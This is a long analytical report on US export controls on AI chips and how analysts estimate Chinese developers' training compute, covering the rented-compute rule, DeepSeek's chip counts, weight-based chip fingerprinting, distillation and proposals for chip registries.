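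BIS exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The exemption could matter a lot in Johor, because recommending videos is central to ByteDance's business. ChinaTalk reports that Chris McGuire, a former US official, warned that a broad reading could make the exemption "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

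The exemption would also be hard to police from outside. Epoch AI points out that many recommendation systems now run on large transformer models, the same general design that chatbots use. A data centre's chips and power use may therefore look much the same whether its tenant is recommending videos or training a chatbot.

Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the recipient plans to do with them. They don't need one if the recipient has an American parent company and the supplier sends the US Bureau of Industry and Security a monthly report. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved companies.

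### What officials would learn from it

The rule would give BIS several kinds of record that outside researchers have had to do without:

| Record | What it would add | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Licence application | Who plans to supply the computing power, and to whom | What the customer later does with it |
| Data centre's customer checks | Who owns or controls the customers | Owners whom the data centre failed to identify |
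| Report of a recommender system | Which chips the exporter says are exempt | Whether they do any other work |
| Monthly report on US-owned recipients | Chip model, quantity, TPP, destination and known end users | Later changes of location or user |

The monthly reports would solve some of the problems with customs statistics. According to National Law Review's summary, they must give the product name and stock number, which identify the chip model, as well as the parties and their ultimate parents. An official would no longer have to infer from a dollar value whether a shipment contained H20s or B200s. But the reports don't have to include serial numbers, so they alone could not show that a chip found in Shanghai was one of those sent to Malaysia.

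They also cover only recipients with American parents, and most of the smuggling probably happens elsewhere. Licence applications should cover other buyers in the five countries, if the exporter applies. Malaysia may add its own records. According to The Vanguard USA, its trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use.

Some use would still not appear in the new records. ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not currently cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. A company can also conceal its identity by using a local firm, as in the hard-drive case, unless someone traces the firm's owners.

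Most of this information would go to BIS or stay in companies' files, so it would not immediately improve public estimates. Congress can release some of it, as the House committee did with the licensing data. Until it does, researchers will probably have to keep inferring tenants from company accounts and press reports.

### An untested rule

By early December 2026 the rule was in force but could still change, because BIS had issued it as an interim final rule and was accepting public comments until 19 January 2027.

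The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over this kind of cloud service, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether existing law allows BIS to impose every part of the rule. A court could therefore uphold the controls on shipping chips but reject those on renting them out.

BIS also says that some rentals were already unlawful. Holland & Knight reports that, in BIS's view, the 2023 restriction on exports "for an entity" in China has always covered data centres where a Chinese remote user uses more than half of the computing power. BIS has asked companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Any disclosures could reveal who was using some of the chips in Johor before November 2026. But a data centre that relied on BIS's earlier advice has an obvious reason to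 contest the new reading instead of reporting a violation.

Enforcement may matter more than any of this. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it firmly. BIS expects about a hundred extra licence applications a year. If the Johor data centres have filed almost none by the February deadline, they may have stopped serving Chinese customers, claimed the recommender exemption or ignored the rule. BIS would need their usage logs to find out which.

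## What does a stock of chips say about a training run?

If BIS learned from a data centre's logs that a Chinese developer was using 10,000 chips, it would still have to work out how large a model the developer could train on them. Analysts usually multiply four numbers:

*training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds*

Trade records can show the number of chips and, if they name the chip model, its peak speed. The analyst has to assume how well the chips perform and how long the developer uses them.

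### 100,000 H100s for 90 days

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s on one model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can do up to 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers but achieves 40% of that speed. The training run then uses about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 50,000 chips | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
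| 30% utilisation | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% utilisation | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 180 days | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit peak speed, still at 40% | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |

Errors in the inputs multiply too. An analyst might know the exact number of chips, but know only that utilisation was between 30% and 50% and that the run lasted 60 to 120 days. The run's total compute could then be anywhere from 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

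An H100 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so two analysts who agree about a cluster's hardware can report figures that differ by a factor of two. The higher figure is right only if the developer trains in 8-bit numbers and still reaches 40% of the 8-bit peak. Some of the work has to stay in longer formats, so the gain is smaller. The mistake is easy to make with H100e because that unit uses 8-bit speeds, while developers often report utilisation as a share of the 16-bit peak.

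Utilisation is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and because runs sometimes stop altogether. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) treats slow running and lost time separately. It assumes that Huawei's chips reach 30% of their peak speed in training, the figure Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 of them, and that a run makes progress only 40 to 75% of the time because of failures, restarts and network delays. Together these give overall utilisation of 12 to 23%, below the 40% in the example.

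Differences in utilisation also affect comparisons between makers. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the peak speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT but does eight to ten times as much work in a large training run. If he is right, H100e overstates the training value of Huawei's chips, relative to Nvidia's, by a factor of 1.6 to 2. He thinks a GB300 does the work of only about three 950DTs in inference, so H100e would understate the relative value of Huawei's chips for that use.

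### Why the result is a ceiling

The formula gives the largest run the chips could support if the developer used them for nothing else, but it can't show that such a run took place.

Developers rarely publish how they divide their chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, roughly $2 billion on running models for users (inference) and $5 billion on research and training. Only a minority of the research and training money went on the final runs of models that OpenAI released. Cunningham likewise thinks the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing needed to produce a model. The rest goes to tests of designs and data, smaller experimental models and further training after that run. Nick Corvino estimates for ChinaTalk that inference accounts for more than three-quarters of the chips China needs.

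Suppose the owner of the 100,000 H100s uses half of them for inference and a fifth of the remaining computing for one final training run. Over a year, that run gets a tenth of the total chip time, equal to about 36 days of the whole cluster. This gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 40% of the figure for 90 days of exclusive use. But a developer in a hurry could pause its experiments and turn customers away for three months, so the 90-day ceiling is the right figure for a government worried about a crash programme, while the lower figure is a better guide to an ordinary year.

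Some chips are in clusters too small for a large training run. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as useful for training the most advanced models. Its figures imply that these clusters hold about 3.6 million of the roughly 6 million H100e available to Chinese companies. Even that threshold is low, since 2,000 H100s would perform only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days on the assumptions above. Fifty such clusters would not equal the 100,000-chip run unless fast links connected them.

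Chips from different makers are also hard to combine, because they use different software, network systems and number formats. Cunningham estimates that Cambricon, one of China's smaller chip makers, shipped about 142,000 chips in 2025, but finds little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several makers' chips. Chips left out of the main training run can still be used for experiments and for serving users, which frees large clusters of matching chips for that run.

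Newer training methods reduce the need for fast links. With DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, separate groups of chips train copies of a model and exchange updates only occasionally. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a version that sends the updates in pieces and needs much less bandwidth, with almost no loss of quality. The researchers simulated training runs for models of up to 100 billion parameters, but the largest model they trained had 4 billion. Large companies can also connect distant sites with fast private networks. Google said in 2023 that it had done this to train Gemini Ultra. An analyst therefore can't assume that the largest building a developer uses limits the size of its largest run. Small clusters belonging to many owners remain much harder to use together.

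Chips also arrive months before developers use them. A chip that reaches a data centre in January might wait until April for power and cooling, spend three months on a training run, and contribute to a model that the developer releases in the autumn. An estimate based on all the chips a country had received by the model's release date would therefore overstate what the developer had available to train it.

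A training run by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, can be roughly compared with the ceiling implied by its chips. Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, which Cunningham thinks were Huawei 910Bs or something similar. At the 910B's published speeds, they would be equivalent to 14,000 to 20,000 H100e and could perform 4 to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

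The model's parameter count and training data give an estimate of the run's size. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, two to calculate the model's prediction and four to work out how to correct it. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. The run therefore took about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, between a sixth and a quarter of the ceiling. Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters would make the estimate 33 times as large. Cunningham estimates that the run lasted about 33 days.

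A small stock of chips doesn't rule out a large training run, because the developer can train for longer. Cunningham puts the main training run for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He estimates that a run of that size would need 81,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips for 30 days or 27,000 for 90 days. With 50,000 chips it would take about 49 days, but it could take from 33 to 146 days depending on utilisation and failures.

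### DeepSeek's 2,048 chips and its 50,000

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, led to a long argument about how many chips the company had. DeepSeek's technical report says training took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, at a rental cost of about $5.58 million, according to OKDIARIO's *Nvidia sells one chip for every four Huawei ships*. The company used 2,048 chips, so the run took about 1,360 hours, or 57 days.

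These numbers are consistent with the size of the model. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 33% of what the chips could have done in those hours at their 16-bit peak, or 17% at their 8-bit peak. This agreement shows that DeepSeek's account is plausible but doesn't verify it, since DeepSeek supplied all the figures.

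In early 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips. In about 56 hours, that many H800s could supply the 2.788 million GPU-hours reported for training DeepSeek-V3. People cited the 50,000 figure to argue that DeepSeek had hidden its real costs, and the smaller number of chips used in the training run to argue that a few chips were enough to build a leading model.

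Both numbers can be right, because DeepSeek's report gives the number of chips used for one run, and SemiAnalysis estimated how many the two companies had in total. DeepSeek could have been using the other chips to run experiments or serve its users, or the hedge fund could have been using them.

The 50,000 chips also had less computing power than 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis thought that about 30,000 of them were H20s, with 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. An H800 has the same rated speed as an H100, but an H20 is worth only 0.15 H100e, so the whole stock comes to about 24,500 H100e. DeepSeek also could not have finished V3 in three days by using every chip, because if each training step were split among 25 times as many chips, each chip would have little to calculate and would spend much of its time waiting.

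DeepSeek's cost figure leaves out earlier research and other experiments, as OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* points out. If the final run used a fifth of the total chip-hours, DeepSeek needed about 14 million chip-hours to produce V3. The stock SemiAnalysis described could have supplied them in 24 days, and 2,048 H800s could have supplied them in just over nine months. V3 is therefore weak evidence of how many chips DeepSeek had.

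Later evidence about the company's stock is inconclusive. According to a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-generation chips. OKDIARIO notes that DeepSeek has confirmed neither the transcript nor the number. If genuine, the figure is much closer to 24,500 H100e than to 50,000 H100s. But it dates from more than a year after the SemiAnalysis estimate, and a founder raising money has a reason to stress how few chips he has. Liang also reportedly said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells.

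DeepSeek may also have had Blackwells of its own. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that the company was developing its next major model on several thousand of them. A senior US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official would not say how the government knew, but predicted DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips from the model.

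### From a model back to its hardware

Analysts can also start with a published model and try to work out which chips produced it, though they often depend on what the developer discloses. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, used public evidence to argue that Tencent and other Chinese companies were using restricted chips. Meituan said that LongCat's chips had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham therefore ruled out Huawei's 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, while the 910B, which has 64, is consistent with Meituan's statement. But developers often disclose nothing, and Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no recoverable sign of the training hardware for over 40% of the models it surveyed.

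Will DePue published his claim about six Chinese models and Blackwell chips in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* in November 2026. His method requires only a model's weights (its parameters).

Before training begins, software fills the model with random-looking numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. PyTorch, the software most developers use, divides the work of filling the model among a chip's processor cores, so the number of cores affects where each value ends up. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives DePue's simplified example. If 48 workers share the job, one of them fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same numbers go to positions 1, 41 and 81. Core counts differ between chip generations.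 Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives 132 for Hopper chips, 148 for Blackwell's B series and 152 for its GB series.

Training overwrites most of the starting values, but some survive, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training text. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and core layout for ones that reproduced the surviving values, then tested the best matches on values he had kept out of the search. *SeedPrints*, a separate paper on tracing where models come from, also supports the idea that a model's random start leaves lasting traces. It uses biases that the seed creates in a model's predictions even before training, though it identifies seeds and not chips.

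The clearest results come from two DeepSeek models. DePue ran the software on a physical B300, which exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An H100 reproduced none of them. For the older V3, the H100 matched and the B300 did not. This supports DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3 on Hopper chips, but H800s and H100s leave the same fingerprint, so the test can't show whether DeepSeek used the H800s it disclosed.

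The matches are far too close to be luck. DePue calculated that the best accidental match in a search of that size would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, and his strongest result for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. However, a perfect score on 24 models is consistent with an error rate of up to about 12%, and it is weaker evidence about developers who want to hide their hardware, since none of these 24 were hidden.

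### Weak points in the fingerprint

The fingerprint comes from the chips that created the model's starting values, a step that takes a tiny fraction of the time that training does. A developer could create the values on one cluster and train the model on another, but this would usually be extra trouble because the training program normally creates them itself when it starts. DePue's inference that Blackwells also did the training is therefore reasonable. But later stages often run elsewhere. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) describes a team that says it did further training on DeepSeek's finished model with 1,000 of Huawei's 910Cs. *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a best guess that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the main training of large models.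 The same model can therefore have a real Blackwell fingerprint and be accurately described in a headline as "trained on Huawei".

A model can also inherit its fingerprint from an earlier model. Moonshot appears to have built Kimi K3.1-Pro by training K3 further, so the six models probably represent only five main runs. An inherited fingerprint could also hide the use of Blackwells. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code is built on weights from the Hopper period, and only a small part of it matches a Blackwell. DePue found Hopper fingerprints in the newest models he could read from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and others, but those companies could have started training the models on Hoppers and continued on newer chips.

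A missing fingerprint is even harder to interpret. DePue found none in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have removed the fingerprint, as the US official predicted, or changed its software for unrelated reasons. Now that the method is public, any developer can defeat it by replacing the unused values before releasing a model, or by not publishing the weights.

AMD's MI300X chip could leave the same pattern if someone switched off about half of its 304 cores. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash using 377 values for which Nvidia and AMD chips give slightly different results. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He could not run the same check on the other five models, but an AMD cluster set up in this odd way seems very unlikely. Even then, the developers would have used controlled hardware, because the US also restricts exports of these AMD chips to China.

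Outside checks of DePue's results have been limited. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, the public code covered five sets of weights by mid-November but not those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but doesn't name them. This uncertainty should be easy to reduce, because an independent laboratory could rent the same chips and repeat the tests.

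Even a confirmed match would not show where the chips were. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand. Training on either set would have left the same fingerprint in Kimi K3.

### How many Blackwells did the models need?

The fingerprint identifies the type of chip but not how many the developer used. DePue estimated the number of chips separately. He calculated the number of operations needed to train each model and divided it by what one chip could do at 35% utilisation in two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash.

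| Model | Developer | Best estimate of Blackwells | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |

The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. This comparison is a useful test of the arithmetic, but the inputs are less certain for some newer models. For example, Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used to train K3, so any estimate of the chips K3 needed includes a guess at that amount.

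Published versions of the estimates also differ. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian news report, gives 4,500 chips for K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and about 12,000 for all five runs. These figures may come from an earlier draft, since The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) says DePue's group revised its report on 12 November. The article also says the group is not confident in its chip counts.

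DePue's best estimates add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 Blackwells, or roughly 16,500 to 23,000 H100e. That is less than 2% of the computing power that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent abroad, and at most about 3.5% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. Either source could have supplied all five runs many times over, so we can't tell from the models which estimate of China's stock is right.

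## Does more hardware mean more capable models?

An analyst who knows exactly which chips trained a model, and for how long, still can't tell from that alone how capable the model is. More computing power usually makes a model more capable. But in early 2025, two developers released models within a month of each other that scored almost the same, although one had used nearly 90 times as much training compute as the other.

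### Why compute should matter

For a decade, developers have built better models largely by training them with more compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that compute is still the biggest factor in which companies can compete with the most capable models available. A company with more chips can test more ideas and then train larger models. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

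The American and Chinese records fit this argument. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

The US has far more computing power than China, though estimates of its advantage range from about 7 to 16 times. Epoch AI's customs-based shares, 72% for the US and about 10% for China, imply a factor of 7. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the advantage at about 10 times. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes another IFP estimate, which compares the leading developers in each country and gives 16. IFP also estimates that the US produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that Chinese companies have narrowed the gap in available computing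 power by buying, smuggling and renting American chips.

Two countries are a very small sample, and they differ in more than chips. The Next Web (2026) reports that private AI investment is 23 times as high in the US as in China, and this money also pays for researchers and data.

A country's total is also a poor guide to what its best-equipped developer can do. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the compute in a single project is what counts. It estimated in 2025 that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese companies together have 14%, so a national project that pooled every chip would roughly match Google's share, though those chips are of several makes and scattered over many sites.

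### How far behind are Chinese models?

Saying that Chinese models are "seven months behind" usually means that American models reached the same score seven months earlier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 distinguishes this lag from a forecast of how long Chinese models will take to reach today's frontier. The lag and the forecast can differ a lot if either side speeds up.

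Even the backward-looking figure depends on which models the analyst compares. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index in April 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking model scored 145.3 three months later, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 nearly eight months after o4-mini. Each score also has a margin of error of two or three points, equivalent to around three months of progress at the frontier's rate of about ten points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

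More recent estimates of the gap mostly fall between three and nine months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Mozilla put open-weight models, which anyone can download, three to six months behind in September 2026. The article also reports that Chinese models might now fall up to nine months behind. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Moonshot claimed Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that a joint US–UK assessment put it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities.

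Gaps in test scores are harder to interpret than gaps in months. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7%, on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Only the difference in points is meaningful on Arena's scale, and a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. By November the leading American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese model 47 on the research firm Artificial Analysis's index, a different measure whose tests had recently changed.

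All these estimates date models by public release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

### The same score from less compute

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations, through better model designs, training methods and data. These gains in algorithmic efficiency weaken the link between a stock of chips and a model's capability, as these figures from Epoch AI's index show.

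| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 130.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 136.5 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |

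Two years after GPT-4, the updated DeepSeek-V3 outscored it with about a sixth of the compute, which implies that efficiency improved at least 2.5-fold a year. It also outscored Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was only nine months older, with an eighth of the compute, which implies an improvement of about 16-fold a year. The higher rate is probably exaggerated, because DeepSeek was unusually efficient and Epoch AI calls its compute figure for Claude speculative. DeepSeek may also have benefited from other companies' models.

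These rates greatly affect what a fixed stock of chips can do. The next table shows how many H100s would be needed, using today's methods, to match the 100,000 in the earlier example.

| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 250,000 | 625,000 |
| 5 times | 500,000 | 2.5 million |
| 16 times | 1.6 million | 26 million |

At the highest rate of efficiency gain, one cluster would be equivalent within two years to more than 20 million H100e, the figure ChinaTalk uses for the world's total stock, so that rate is very unlikely to last. Even the lowest rate would outweigh many errors in a chip count. An analyst who missed half of a developer's chips would be off by a factor of two, which is less than one year's efficiency gain at that rate.

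These gains matter a great deal to a government that wants to know when a rival will reach some dangerous capability, because the rival could get there without importing another chip. They matter less for who is ahead, because a tenfold gap in compute remains if both sides use the same improvements.

Epoch AI doubts that developers with few chips improve their methods faster than rivals with more chips, even though they have a strong reason to save compute. Testing a new method takes compute, and some methods help more in larger runs. Copying a method is easier. Several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, and DeepSeek-R1 may have used only a tenth of that model's training compute. But a developer that copies a method still needs perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader keeps advancing. The leader can also copy useful ideas.

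American models trained with more compute aren't reliably more capable. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Grok 4 took about 7.6 times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored lower, although both compute figures are speculative. Epoch AI thinks the Grok models were probably inefficient for their size.

It's hard to repeat these comparisons for newer models. Epoch AI's table has no compute figure for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025, and public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026 are lacking. Estimates for Chinese models are easier to find. Kimi K3, for example, is estimated to have taken 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only slightly more than GPT-4 took in 2023. But without figures for American models, nobody outside the companies can say how much more compute the leading models of 2026 required.

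### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation lets a developer benefit from another company's chips. A strong "teacher" model produces answers, and the developer trains its own "student" model to imitate them. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now use more than half of their compute for techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A student model can acquire some of the resulting skills without repeating that training.

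Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can take very little compute. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of data. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that much text takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of what R1 took. One server with eight H100s could do it in three days. However, the student must already be a capable model, and this calculation leaves out the much larger amount of compute used to train it originally.

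Student models also need to be fairly large. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distillation therefore reduces the need for chips without removing it, a limit that The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* also notes.

Chinese companies appear to be collecting output from American models on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The chips that generated those messages were running models for an American company, so no count of Chinese hardware would include them.

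According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates from past progress that the sixteenfold gap in compute should produce an American lead of about 13 months. Using evidence such as the R1 experiments, IFP then estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months.

Capability tends to rise by a similar amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, so half of a sixteenfold lead corresponds to a factor of four. Distillation would then be worth about as much to Chinese developers as four times their compute. Epoch AI similarly concluded that distillation probably reduces the compute needed severalfold, but not tenfold. Both estimates draw on the R1 experiments, so they aren't independent.

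The 6.5 months that remain are close to the observed lag. But if American companies' unreleased models add two months to their true lead, the lag is nearer nine months, which leaves only about four for distillation, stolen secrets and copied methods combined. IFP's policy report instead gives a tenfold advantage and a lead of about eight months, plus another seven if the US could stop distillation. The seven-month figure comes from the US industry, which has an interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors. Anthropic makes the strongest version of the case, arguing that closing the gaps in export controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

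Others are less sure that distillation matters that much. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* points out that a teacher model's answers can interact unpredictably with what the student model has already learned, and don't always improve the student. Distillation may also help little with reinforcement learning, which Chinese developers would still have to do themselves.

Anthropic's new defences against distillation may provide a test of IFP's claim. Anthropic says they have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find workarounds. If IFP is right and the defences hold, the gap should grow over the next year even if China loses no chips. But the US restricted rented chips in November 2026, so either change could explain a wider gap. Chinese developers will also keep what their models have already learned.

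### Months of compute and months of capability

ChinaTalk has estimated how many months the restriction on rented chips could delay China's compute growth. With a three-month delay, Chinese companies would have in June the large-cluster compute they would otherwise have had in March. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. Stopping half of the rentals would therefore mean a delay of more than five months.

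The same cut in chips delays a country longer if its remaining stock grows slowly. ChinaTalk's figures imply that rented chips make up about 1.2 million of the 3.6 million H100e in China's large clusters. If China lost all of them at once, it would need to increase the remaining 2.4 million by half to recover. That would take seven months if the stock doubles every year, or a little over four if it triples.

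ChinaTalk warns that months of compute delay are not months of capability. Chinese developers can still distil American models, copy proven methods or steal a model's weights, and they keep improving their own methods during the delay, so their models should fall behind less than their hardware. If a factor of 16 in compute is worth 13 months of capability, as in IFP's conversion, losing a third of the chips (a factor of 1.5) sets capability back about two months, compared with four to seven months of compute delay.

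Two months may be an underestimate if a shortage also slows experiments. Zhipu AI delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. Even a company with an excellent distilled or stolen model needs chips to serve it to many users.

### Small holdings and military use

An army can use a leading model without training one. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and institutes, many of them with defence ties. If all 56 were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, they would take about 34 years to complete a training run as large as Kimi K3's, but less than ten hours to train the 32-billion-parameter student model on R1's answers.

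The 56 chips could also run a very large model. DeepSeek has published the weights of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, which take up about 1.6 terabytes at one byte per parameter. With 80 gigabytes each, the chips have almost 4.5 terabytes of memory, enough for two copies. An institute could use them to analyse documents or write code on its own premises, without sending secret material to an outside company.

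There are signs of military interest in adapting models this way. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reviewed Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and found some on how to distil models without being detected. Researchers affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote much of this work.

A purchase by a defence-linked university is weak evidence of a military capability, since the same chips could run weather simulations or a student's research project. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, regards access to leading models as necessary but not sufficient for a military advantage, because armed forces also have to integrate, test and deploy them. A contract that named the intended software and the unit receiving it would therefore be better evidence of military use than a larger number of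 chips.

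## Would a chip registry or location checks settle the matter?

The US has tried checking exported computers before. A defence act that Congress passed in late 1997 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a high-performance computer to any of about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. The rule applied to computers that could perform more than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second, a tiny fraction of what one H100 can do. Commerce officials also had to check each machine after delivery.

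Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, reviewed the checks in 1998 and thought the visits helped detect and deter diversion. But a visit could confirm only where a computer was, not how its owner used it. Some governments, including China's, also restricted the visits. In December 2000 the auditors called the controls ineffective, largely because a buyer could link many computers, each below the limit, into one powerful machine.

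AI developers link thousands of chips as a matter of course, so newer proposals keep track of individual chips.

### What a registry would record

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for monitoring AI training through its hardware, included a directory of chip owners. Much like a national car register, the directory would list each chip from when it is made until it is scrapped, with the entry updated whenever the chip changes hands.

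| Event | What the registry records | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Serial number and chip model | The maker leaves some chips off the list |
| Assembly | The server that holds the chip | Someone later swaps the chips |
| Sale | Buyer, parent company and delivery address | The buyer is a front for someone else |
| Installation | Data centre and date | The chip stays in its box or never arrives |
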